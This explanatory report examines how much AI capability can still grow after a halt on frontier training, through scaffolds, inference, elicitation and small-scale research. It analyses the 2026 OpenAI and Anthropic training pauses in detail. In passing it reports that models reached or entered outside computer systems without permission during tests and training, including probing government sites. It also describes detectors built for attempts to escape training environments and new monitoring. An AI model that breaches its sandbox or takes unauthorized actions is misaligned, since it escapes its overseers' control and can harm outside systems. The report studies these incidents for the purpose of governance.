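# AI progress that continues after a halt on frontier training

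## What a training halt stops and what can still improve

A training halt stops frontier training runs, the very large computing jobs that produce AI models as good as or better than the current best. A company can adopt a halt on its own, or a law or treaty can impose one on many companies. Either kind of halt leaves in place the existing models, the chips they run on, and the people who know how to improve them. If every frontier training run stopped today, how much better could AI systems still become, and for how long would they keep improving?

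In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It did not call for "a pause on AI development in general", and it asked laboratories to spend the time making existing systems more accurate, reliable and transparent. Nine days later, the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) suggested that a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold of computation, since most researchers considered total computation a good proxy for a model's power.

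Critics soon pointed out that some AI progress would continue during such a pause. AI improves partly because training runs grow and partly because researchers find better methods, which they usually test on small models first. They train models of several sizes and extrapolate from the results, so they have a fair idea of how a method will perform before they use it in a large run. Some critics concluded that even an indefinite stop on larger runs would at most double the time until much more advanced AI arrived. *Pause For Thought*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, contains a similar argument that a pause might slow work on algorithms very slightly, because researchers would lack big models to test ideas on, and would not slow hardware improvement at all.

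Small experiments may sustain only limited progress, because many of them together use a great deal of computing power and some methods prove their worth only at scale. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, points to evidence that the benefit of some important methods grows with the size of the training run, so part of what looks like steady invention may come from running a few good ideas on ever more chips. It is still unclear how much progress small experiments could sustain on their own, but it is now close to a standard assumption among people who design halts that they could sustain some. Finke (2026) writes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a cap on training computation "will not pause AI development", because data and algorithms will keep getting better. The question is also no longer hypothetical. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses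 training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI had paused training twice in three months by late September 2026.

### How developers make and use a model

Frontier models are neural networks, which are large sets of connected units. A number called a weight sets the strength of each connection, and the weights store what the model has learned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), to which over 100 independent experts contributed, plainly describes how developers arrive at these weights.

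Developers first collect and clean an enormous amount of text, images and other data. During pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but needs more work before it is very useful.

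Post-training continues to change a model's weights after pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on chosen examples, such as a large collection of radiological images. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the training process rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Software can often check answers in mathematics and computer code, which lets developers run reinforcement learning on a very large scale in those areas.

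A developer can save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, at any point during training. A product normally runs on a checkpoint. Its weights are fixed, so the model does not learn from users' questions unless someone trains it again.

Running the finished model is called inference. Every answer uses computing power, and a developer can let the model use more. Reasoning models, for instance, write out intermediate steps before they answer, and working for longer helps with harder problems. A developer can also run many copies at the same time.

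On its own, a language model takes in text and puts out text. Developers turn it into an agent by building a scaffold, also called a harness. This software gives the model tools (such as a web browser or a place to run code), a memory and standing instructions. It also feeds the result of each action back to the model until the task is done. A better scaffold can make the same checkpoint considerably more useful without changing its weights.

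### Where a halt can cut

A halt can stop this sequence early or late. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes stopping it early with a "Compute Pause Button", a set of rules and technical controls that would prevent training runs beyond a critical threshold of computation. Inference, scaffold development and research on smaller models would continue.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) go much further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their draft treaty, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would prohibit training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used to measure computation. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. The ceiling is low, at about a quarter of the computation used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. They also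 restrict research, because they think better algorithms and software could keep making AI more capable even with the ceiling in place.

Even this broad halt leaves existing models in service. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which covers how inspectors could check such limits, describes companies that would have to stop researching frontier capabilities but could keep offering the models they already had.

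| Activity | What it changes | Halt on large training runs only | Draft treaty of Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Creates the weights | Stops above the threshold | Stops above 10^24 operations |
| Post-training | Adjusts the weights | Depends on the wording | Stops above 10^23 operations |
| Scaffold-building | The software around the model | Continues | Continues unless it counts as restricted research |
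| Inference | How much work the model does | Continues | Continues, with monitoring of large groups of chips |
| Research on training methods | What a future run could achieve | Continues | Stops where it advances frontier AI |

Halts differ most in how they treat post-training, and fine-tuning an existing model is especially hard to classify. It is technically training because it alters the weights, but it starts from a finished model and can take very few resources. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples generated by stronger ones. Under the 2023 letter, Fortune (2023) reported, companies could keep developing and refining their existing systems. By contrast, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form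 of post-training, in the summer of 2026. Scher and colleagues set a separate, lower limit of 10^23 operations for post-training and apply it to existing models.

The effect of a training compute threshold depends on which computation counts toward it. If all the computation ever used to train a model counts, a model already over the limit cannot be trained any further. If only new computation counts, a company can still do a lot of fine-tuning on its best model. This choice can matter more than where the threshold is set, because post-training has recently accounted for a growing share of AI progress.

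### What counts as residual progress

Residual progress means every capability gain that people or AI systems make after a halt takes effect, through activities the halt does not cover. It has four main sources:

- Developers can build better scaffolds and improve their elicitation, which is the work of finding out how to get a model's best performance from it.
- They can spend more computing power on inference, so that a model works longer on each problem or many copies work at once.
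- They can put existing models to work on AI research, for example writing code and designing experiments.
- Researchers can look for better training methods and data through experiments too small for the halt to cover.

There is good reason to expect more than small gains from post-training and extra computation at the time of use. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from these two sources, while earlier ones came largely from bigger initial training. This is only a rough guide to progress under a halt, because the halt may also cover post-training, and reasoning models needed extra training before they could make good use of extra time. A model with fixed weights may therefore gain less from extra computation than the recent record suggests.

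Existing models can also have abilities that nobody has used yet. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of off-the-shelf coding agents a field or topic, access to the literature and computing tools, and an instruction to make real progress and not stop, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced research notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. Gusev and Bernal Neira had checked only part of this output, and found no major scientific error in that part. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released nearly two months earlier, produced some of the results. It did this work without any further training after its release, once someone had given it the task and the tools.

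The same paper describes a much larger effort, which OpenAI announced in September 2026. About ten thousand agents worked for 88 hours and produced a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time under a smooth external force. It took another 17 hours to put the proof into a form that a computer can check, and to check it. The agents generated about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Neither case is a controlled measurement of what better scaffolds or more inference add, but both involve work that a halt on training runs would not by itself prevent.

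Residual progress is progress that would continue even if everyone complied with the halt. To reduce it, governments or companies would have to widen the halt itself. Residual progress excludes breaches, such as a company training a large model in secret or disguising one large run as several small ones. Breaches also make AI more capable, but the remedy for them is better inspection and enforcement.

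Training by developers outside the halt is another separate issue. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. This matters a great deal to whether a one-country halt is worthwhile, but it doesn't show how much progress the halted developers could still make with the models they already have.

### Gains during the halt and gains for afterwards

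Some residual progress is a realised gain, meaning that it makes AI systems more capable while the halt is still in force. For example, an engineer might change a scaffold so that the model must run its code against tests before handing it over. The same checkpoint would then complete more programming tasks right away.

An improvement in training methods raises capability only when someone trains a new model with it. Suppose researchers find a better way to filter training data, and small test models improve as a result. The best existing model doesn't improve, because it was trained on the old data and its weights haven't changed. Epoch AI describes such improvements as reducing the computation needed to reach a given level of capability. If the halt ends, the first developers to resume training can use all the improvements made in the meantime, along with any better chips that have arrived.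 *Pause For Thought* calls this prospect "compute overhang" and gives it as a reason to doubt short pauses.

Whether a gain is stored or realised depends on the kind of halt. Under a fixed cap on computation, developers can still train new models below the cap, and better methods improve those models every year. Scher and colleagues expect that by the time a treaty took effect, models trained at the limit they propose would be more capable, perhaps much more, than models of that size were in 2025. If such a model overtook the best one from before the halt, stored gains would have become realised ones without any breach. Some discoveries produce realised gains immediately. For example, a faster way to run models lets a company run more copies on the same chips.

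Realised gains matter for judging how quickly a halt works, which can be measured in three ways. Formal latency is the time from detecting the trigger (the event or test result that sets off the halt) until the covered training stops. Effective latency is the formal latency plus the number of months it would have taken to make the realised gains at the pre-halt rate of progress. Settling time is the calendar time from the halt until capability stops rising.

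Suppose a company detects a dangerous ability in a model on 1 March and shuts down its training runs on 1 April, so the formal latency is one month. Over the next year, better scaffolds and heavier use of inference improve its systems as much as four months of progress did before the halt, and then the gains stop. The effective latency is five months, because the company ends up with systems about as capable as if it had trained for four more months and then frozen everything. The settling time is twelve months, which is how long the gains took to arrive after the halt.

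Stored gains do not count toward this sum until they are used. Existing models may help build better scaffolds, which then make those models more useful in the next round of research. The gains from this loop could shrink with each round and eventually stop, or they could continue for as long as the halt lasts. If they continue, capability has no settling time and the effective latency keeps growing.

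## Establishing what a halt covers: the company pauses of 2026

Any estimate of residual progress starts with a list of the activities that the halt allows to continue. Headlines about a company pausing its training seldom give enough detail to make that list.

In 2026, two companies each stopped part of their frontier work twice. OpenAI paused some training in July and August, then paused more broadly in late September. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, halted some reinforcement learning over the summer, and in November it put off pretraining its next model until at least January 2027. The first three pauses followed incidents in which the companies' models reached or entered outside computer systems without permission during tests or training. Anthropic says no incident prompted the November delay.

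### OpenAI in July and August

OpenAI's summer pause consisted of several stops with different end dates. Right after the July incident, OpenAI paused inference by its frontier models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a restricted way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed the workloads one by one to decide which could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and used that time to strengthen and test the computing environments in which its models train and to extend its monitoring.

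Another pause affected Astra, a model OpenAI was still developing. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, the company could no longer rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", a threshold for dangerous hacking ability in its safety rules. It therefore paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. By 18 August, some Astra training and evaluation met them, but many workloads had still not moved to the new, more secure environments. OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work first.

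OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller-scale training and evaluations to check how its models behaved and whether its safeguards worked. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted the run on 28 August. On 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

This pause has no single end date. The two-week stop was over by 18 August, the large run restarted ten days later, and a few experiments were still on hold in September. OpenAI did not publish the first or last day of the two-week stop. Each workload had to meet the new security requirements before resuming, and the largest run also needed more evidence that the models were behaving as intended. OpenAI did not publish a test score or other fixed standard for that evidence.

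Some of the slowdown continued after the pause ended. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the inference it checked, and wrote that the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". A company that restarts all its training runs with such measures in place may still progress more slowly than before.

### OpenAI in September

After a further incident on 20 September, OpenAI stopped one training run. It then paused, in the company's words, "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models (quoted in Prokerala, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026). The pause would last until OpenAI had confirmed its fix and done more red-teaming (attacking its own defences to find weak points). The company decided not to resume training the model involved in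 the incident.

OpenAI decided on Friday 25 September to pause training of its latest models, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. The company said it expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI developed.

OpenAI's sentence is ambiguous about whether pretraining stopped. If "with tool-use" applies only to inference, OpenAI stopped all training of its most capable models. If it also applies to training and evaluation, OpenAI stopped only the training in which a model uses tools. That is mostly reinforcement learning, so pretraining could have continued. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* describes what later restarted as reinforcement learning and internal use, which fits the second reading but doesn't prove it.

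OpenAI announced in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, dated 23 October, that frontier training had resumed. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report on that announcement, gives the actual resumption date as 1 October. The general pause therefore lasted about six days, although the public announcements of the pause and the resumption were four weeks apart.

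The pause also seems to have had an exception. According to BNN Bloomberg, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to attack its new defences, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training. OpenAI wrote that it had used its strongest models for this work, so they were apparently doing skilled technical work with tools while most such use was on hold. Since OpenAI could hardly test its defences against strong models without running such models, a longer halt with similar terms for resuming would need a similar exception. An estimate of residual progress should include the exempted work.

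### Anthropic's halt to some reinforcement learning

Anthropic disclosed its own summer pause on 31 August. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had paused "higher-risk RL environments" on unreleased models for several weeks. A reinforcement learning (RL) environment consists of tasks, the software in which a model attempts them, and the rules for scoring the results. During the pause, Anthropic built an automatic detector for attempts to escape such an environment.

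By 31 August most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some high-risk environments still needed a manual review and others an updated detector. Anthropic had also paused outside organisations' cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models and, briefly, its own evaluations. Both had resumed, the outside ones under new security practices. Anthropic did not give start or end dates for any of these pauses. It had disclosed the first incidents on 30 July and said it had made the changes over the past month, so most of the halt probably fell in August.

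News reports made Anthropic's halt sound broader than it was. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, writes that the company "paused training of unreleased models for several weeks", which could mean all its training. Anthropic's own description covers only the riskier environments. The commentary *Anthropic Has Some Alignment Problems* judges the halt smaller than OpenAI's two-week pause. That seems likely, but outsiders can't check because neither company published the share of its training or chips that it stopped.

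Staff transfers can also be confused with training halts. Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, mention that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Anthropic says the transfer was part of an effort that began in April, and most of the teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work by early summer. Also in April, the company froze all changes to its main RL environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. It didn't report stopping any training run for this. The freeze and the transfers may have slowed progress as much as some pauses do, but they are not training halts in the sense used here.

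Outsiders may not know that a pause is happening. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (19 August 2026) reports Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevented the behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Anthropic's own halt was probably under way at the time or had just ended.

### Anthropic's delay of its next pretraining run

The fourth case is the only one that certainly affects pretraining. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive called a full stop to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but argued that developers should slow down (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security protecting its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces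 the passage about the delay.

*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic has not paused its smaller-scale internal research and development. Amodei, who heads the company, wrote in a footnote that he expected this work to make up "some (but far from all) of the delay", but he gave no fraction. If small-scale research recovered a third of a six-week delay, the next model would arrive about four weeks later than planned, or the loss in capability would equal that from a four-week delay. Much of this recovery would be a stored gain.

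Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. The company is judging its own readiness, as OpenAI did. It has also moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to alignment, security and monitoring, after moving dozens earlier in the autumn. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes a further limit, a 14-day waiting period before Anthropic uses a new frontier model to improve future ones. The delay was still in force in early December 2026.

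### The activities side by side

"Unknown" in the table means that the companies' announcements and the reports on them leave the point open.

| Activity | OpenAI, July–August | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, summer | Anthropic, from November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Unknown | Unknown (wording ambiguous) | Unknown | Next run delayed to January or later |
| Reinforcement learning | Stopped for two weeks on the latest models; largest run held until 28 August | Stopped for the most capable models | Stopped in higher-risk environments | Unknown |
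| Evaluation | Partly stopped; smaller-scale tests continued | Stopped for the most capable models, apart from security testing | Cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models stopped, then resumed | Continued, with extra tests of one frontier model |
| Internal use | Tool-using research work stopped, then resumed in steps | Tool-using work stopped for the most capable models | Continued, with more monitoring | Limited for one frontier model |
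| Research experiments | Smaller-scale training continued; some small runs held back | Outside the pause for less capable models | Unknown | Smaller-scale research continued |
| Product releases | Astra delayed until early September | Unknown; developer conference went ahead on 29 September | Continued, with Claude Opus 5.5 in September | Two models released on 9 November; others held back at an unstated time |
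| Public service | No stop reported | No stop reported | Continued | Continued |

None of the four pauses took a public model out of service, so customers could keep building scaffolds around these models and running them as much as they could afford. None of the announcements mentions a stop to scaffold work inside the companies, although the limits on tool use must have made some of it harder in July and September.

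OpenAI's pauses restricted internal use much more than a cap on training would. When the company stopped its best models from using tools, they could no longer run code for its researchers, so it briefly restricted AI-assisted research as well as training. Anthropic's pretraining delay leaves most of that research in place. This difference may matter more than how long each pause lasted, and grouping all four cases as "training pauses" would obscure it.

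Most of the unknown cells are in the rows for pretraining and reinforcement learning, the activities an outsider most needs to know about. An outsider should therefore make two estimates, one assuming the activity stopped and one assuming it continued. For OpenAI's September pause, the first estimate assumes that every large run was idle for six days, and the second assumes that a pretraining run lost no time.

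### Why release dates mislead

New AI systems kept appearing during and soon after the pauses. OpenAI released Astra as GPT-6 Astra in early September, days after restarting its large reinforcement learning run. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI considered the model substantially more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, its best public model until then. Rojas notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, Claude Haiku 5.5 in October, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, the month its next pretraining run should have begun.

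On 6 October, five days after resuming training, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Retraction Watch (2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* that they contained solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. Judging by the dates alone, a reader might conclude that the pauses had made no difference, or that capability had jumped while training was paused.

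A model's release usually comes well after its main training, because the company first tests it, trains it to refuse dangerous requests, builds safeguards around it and gives selected partners early access. OpenAI had striking results from Astra by 7 August, about a month before the public could use it, and wrote in *Path to Astra* that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen those protections. Most of the ability that the public first saw in September must therefore have existed by early August. Some may have come later, because the summer pause interrupted some of Astra's training, and OpenAI has not said how much the later training added.

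The mathematics manuscripts are harder to date. Five days is very little time to train a new frontier model, so the model's weights were probably almost finished before the September pause. The posting date doesn't show when the model produced the proofs. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. If the model used tools, it presumably did the work before the pause or in the first days of October. If it worked without tools, the pause didn't cover the work, which could have continued throughout.

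Release dates can also hide progress, because a company's best internal system can improve while it holds back new releases. According to Rojas, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had held back the general release of new frontier models until it had better detectors for misuse.

An estimate should start from the best internal model on the day of the halt. An analyst who starts from the best public model will count every finished but unreleased model as residual progress, and so overestimate how much progress continued after the halt. Releasing a finished model still matters, because it gives the public a more capable model and lets thousands of outside developers start building scaffolds for it. Their improvements are realised gains if they come after the halt, even though the model's weights were complete before it.

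To establish when a gain occurred, researchers would need to know when each checkpoint finished training and how it scored on the same tests at regular intervals, with its scaffold and inference budget recorded each time. Neither company has published such a series for any of the four pauses.

### Was Anthropic's delay a real pause?

Some readers doubted that Anthropic had given anything up. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether the company had just finished pretraining some new models and would now use the time and computing power for post-training, "as part of a natural cycle rather than a meaningful pause".

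The suspicion is reasonable because developers leave gaps between frontier pretraining runs. After a run, they need many of the same chips for reinforcement learning and for serving customers, and the next run may have to wait for new data, new methods or a new data centre. If January was always the likely start, Anthropic could announce a delay without giving anything up.

In the passage of his essay that StanislavKrym reproduces, Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He says their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so six weeks would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. Six weeks may matter even more at Anthropic's current speed, since the evaluator METR estimated in November 2026 that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

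This shows that a real six-week delay would be costly, but not that the run would otherwise have started in November, which the commenter doubted. Outsiders' only evidence for the November start is Amodei's statement that it was the plan.

Other commenters gave reasons to believe it. RogerDearnaley pointed out that Anthropic was moving researchers away from capability work, which sets the company back regardless of when the next run was due. Jacob Young thought that employees would expose a false public claim of this kind. Afterimage argued that Amodei would be throwing away trust for a very small gain. These arguments about incentives make an invented delay unlikely. They are much weaker against the milder possibility that the November date was real but already slipping for ordinary reasons.

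Internal schedules and chip records could settle the question by showing when Anthropic had planned to start the run, whether the data and machines were ready, and what the reserved chips were used for instead. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside experts with access like that of employees, who would be well placed to check these records. Until someone does, the best reading is probably that Anthropic did postpone a planned run, but that this slowed its progress by less than six weeks. The footnote about smaller-scale research supports the second part of that reading, as does the likelihood that Anthropic used the chips for other work.

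### What the pauses can show about a longer halt

The 2026 pauses are good evidence of what companies can do at short notice. Within five days of the incident, OpenAI extended its September stop from one run to nearly all tool-using work on its best models, and it restarted within another week. Both companies stopped some activities and continued others. OpenAI's summer pause also shows that companies may restart work in stages over several weeks. People drafting a law or treaty can learn from this that "training" is too coarse a term, and that the public may hear about the start or end of a pause weeks late.

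The company pauses of 2026 are poor evidence on how fast capability rises during a halt. Suppose some measure of capability normally doubles every four months. It would rise by about 3.5% in six days and 8% in two weeks. If progress continued at half the usual speed during a two-week pause, the measure would rise by about 4%. No current test of AI ability can reliably distinguish a 4% rise from an 8% rise, especially when the company changes its models and scaffolds at the same time. Over a full year, the measure would rise eightfold at normal speed and less than threefold at half speed, a difference that would be easy to detect.

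A long halt would also change how people behave. During these pauses everybody expected training to resume soon, so the companies had good reason to keep their teams together and their next runs prepared. Over a year or two, researchers might leave or switch to working on scaffolds and inference, and managers would find other uses for idle chips. The companies would also run out of finished but unreleased models, so public releases would slow even if internal research did not.

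Each company also paused while its rivals were free to continue. It could still learn from their publications and products, and it knew that it would lose customers if it stopped for long. A halt that covered every leading developer would remove much of that pressure and some of those outside ideas. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee whom Nolan interviewed, called the temporary slowdowns a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". Both companies have endorsed a letter in which more than 1,100 AI workers asked the United States government to help build a mechanism for slowing development if necessary. So far no such mechanism has halted several developers at once, and the gains available during a long halt have to be estimated from other evidence, one source at a time.

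## Estimating gains from scaffolds, tools and elicitation

The 2026 pauses left customers free to build better software around public models, and most proposed halts would do the same. With the same weights, GPT-5.6 Sol has scored from 13% to 98% on one set of puzzle games, depending on the software people built around it. But only a small part of that range would count as progress under a halt, because much of the software already existed when the model came out.

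### How a model with fixed weights comes to do more

The puzzle games belong to ARC-AGI-3, a test that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and a list of legal moves, but no rules or goal, and has to work out both by playing. The score depends on how many levels the player finishes and how many moves it takes compared with a human baseline. A score of 100% means finishing every level at least as efficiently as the baseline. Anyone can play 25 of the games, and the foundation holds others back for official scores.

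In the simplest setup for playing the public ARC-AGI-3 games, a program shows the model the grid, the model answers with a move, and the program makes the move and shows the new grid. Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, scored 13.3% on these games in the official version of this setup, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

Sol's main handicap was a lack of memory. After each move, the official setup discarded the model's private reasoning. Sol could see its earlier moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again every turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the setup also deleted the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long records instead of cutting them off, a method called compaction, Sol's score rose to 38.3% and it wrote about a sixth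 as much text.

Tools let a model offload work that it does badly in words. In the game, Sol could write a short program that lists every object on the grid and reports what changed after each move. Zeng, Wang and colleagues went further in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* with a scaffold called Schema, which has the model write the rules of the game as a program, check the program's predictions against the moves already played, and use the program to search for a plan before making real moves. Sol scored 95.35% on the public games this way in the month of its release.

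The wording of the instructions also matters. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) tested two versions of one instruction on Sol, running inside Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent. The first told the model to continue until it had finished. The second told it to stop and report whenever it met a problem or was unsure how to proceed. A script answered these reports by reminding the model of its goal and telling it to carry on, and no human read them. With the second version, Sol's average score rose from 70.8% to 77.3% at its second-highest reasoning setting, and from 89.6% to 91.0% at the highest.

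A scaffold can also divide the game among several copies of the model. One might explore, another write the program of rules, and a third check it for mistakes. A fresh copy may notice an error that the first one keeps repeating, but copies can also duplicate work or mislead one another.

Finally, a scaffold can collect several candidate answers and choose among them. In the game, it could run five plans through the program of rules and play the shortest one that works. How well this works depends on how reliably the scaffold can check the candidates. When Sol scored below 80 on a game, Zeng and colleagues reran that game at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better score. A player facing a new task has no official score to choose by, so the 95.35% somewhat overstates what a single attempt would achieve.

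### Measuring a gain in training compute

A rise of ten percentage points can mean a lot on one test and little on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, therefore converted improvements into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to produce the same improvement. The measurement has four steps:

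1. Train a model as efficiently as possible with an amount of compute C, and measure its score without the enhancement.
2. Measure the score of a model trained with the same C, this time with the enhancement.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the enhancement would need to reach the higher score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" relies on published results rather than new experiments. It estimates an enhancement's compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to increase to improve performance by the same amount. The estimates come from cases where a small enhanced model beat a larger plain one, which often gives only a lower bound. Toolformer, for example, was a small language model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. On tests of factual knowledge,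 mathematics and questions about dates, it beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on those tests was above 20. On question answering, it beat a model trained with about 7 times its compute, which shows only that the gain was above 7.

Davidson and colleagues sorted the enhancements into five types. The table gives one example of each.

| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of each use |
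|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer | Over 20 on some tests | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Asking the model to think step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Scaffolding | An agent that tries, reviews and retries | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times |
| Choosing among solutions | A second model rates 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times |
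| Data | Fine-tuning a small model on a larger one's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | About 2.5% | Unchanged |

Most of the surveyed enhancements were equivalent to using more than 5 times the training compute, and some to more than 20 times. The extra training typically cost less than 1% of the original run. These figures are now out of date, though people still cite them as a reason to expect large gains from finished models. The models of that period mostly had no training in reasoning step by step or using tools. A model from late 2026 has had a great deal of both, so an analyst can't multiply its training compute by 9 to account for step-by-step reasoning.

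A strict halt would also have ruled out many of the gains. Of the 16 techniques in the survey's summary, 11 involved fine-tuning, including every technique for tools, data and choosing among solutions. Techniques for choosing among solutions sometimes trained a separate model to rate answers, which a halt might treat differently from changing the main model's weights. Only some prompting and scaffolding techniques required no training, and they multiplied the compute needed for each use of the model by roughly 5 to 100. If a halt freezes the weights, most of the gains from the remaining techniques on the 2023 list therefore overlap with the gains from using more inference compute, and an estimate should count the overlap only once.

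The measure has limits. More training compute usually improves a model on all kinds of tasks, whereas a calculator helps with arithmetic. Gains can also depend on the size of the model. Davidson and colleagues could not say how much several enhancements would add when used together, which is what someone planning a halt most needs to know. Their third step requires a family of models with known training compute, and leading developers no longer publish that figure. METR's 2024 experiments and the 2026 scaffold studies report plain test scores instead.

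### Post-training and scaffolding compared in 2024

In 2024, the evaluator METR published experiments that separately measured the gains from a developer's own post-training and the gains outsiders could add afterwards. It tested a series of agents on 195 tasks, including programming, server repair, difficult science questions and rough numerical estimates. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task.

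METR first gave successive versions of GPT-4 the same scaffold, which had little more than a command line and Python. The base model succeeded at 5% of the tasks, and the June 2023 version, which OpenAI had post-trained, succeeded at 30%.

METR then kept the June version and improved the scaffold. It switched to OpenAI's tool-use format and added tools for browsing, editing files and viewing images. In the most elaborate version, the agent generated eight possible actions at every step and took the one that scored highest on a reward model (a model trained to rate actions). The success rate rose from 30% to 38%. Each figure has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the rise could be due to chance. Two popular open-source scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's simple one.

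Post-training thus accounted for about three-quarters of the total rise. A halt that stopped post-training would have prevented that part of the rise. It might also have kept METR from fine-tuning the same model on 8,947 human ratings to make the reward model.

The split is rough. METR spent only a day or two trying to get good performance from the base model, which probably exaggerates what post-training added. It could fine-tune only through OpenAI's public service, which may have reduced the gains from its own work. It also chose tasks it expected to be about the right difficulty for these agents, which can inflate every difference between them. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to improve a model dramatically once its developer has competently trained it to act as an agent, though it expected substantial room for improvement to remain.

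### What scaffolds add to the models of 2026

ARC-AGI-3 results seem to contradict METR's conclusion. ARC Prize now scores models in two setups. In the Standard setup, which is the same for every company, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter setup also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and uses compaction, as the company's own products do. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports that the model scored 62.7% in the Standard setup and 99.9% with the adapter.

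Newer models show similar gaps. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the Standard setup and 100% in the one adapted to OpenAI's models. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% and 97.5%. Extra computing power can't explain the difference for GPT-6 Astra, because its best adapted run cost about $19,000 and its best Standard run about $26,000. On the games it solved in both setups, it used roughly half as many tokens in the adapted setup.

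The news site The Decoder reported that ARC Prize, responding to OpenAI's results with Sol, said official scores leave out company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. That is sensible for ranking models, but the adapted score is the better starting point for estimating residual progress, because OpenAI already used both settings in ChatGPT and Codex. The 30-point difference between GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores measures the effect of what the Standard setup leaves out. If a halt had begun on the day the model came out, those points would not have been a gain still to be discovered.

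Mixing the two kinds of score can also make progress look faster than it was. ARC Prize's *Results*, a public table of scores, lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% on 9 July and GPT-6 at 99.95% on 2 September. The July score comes from the Standard setup, while the September score evidently comes from the adapter. In the Standard setup alone, the score rose from about 8% to 63%, which is still a very large increase.

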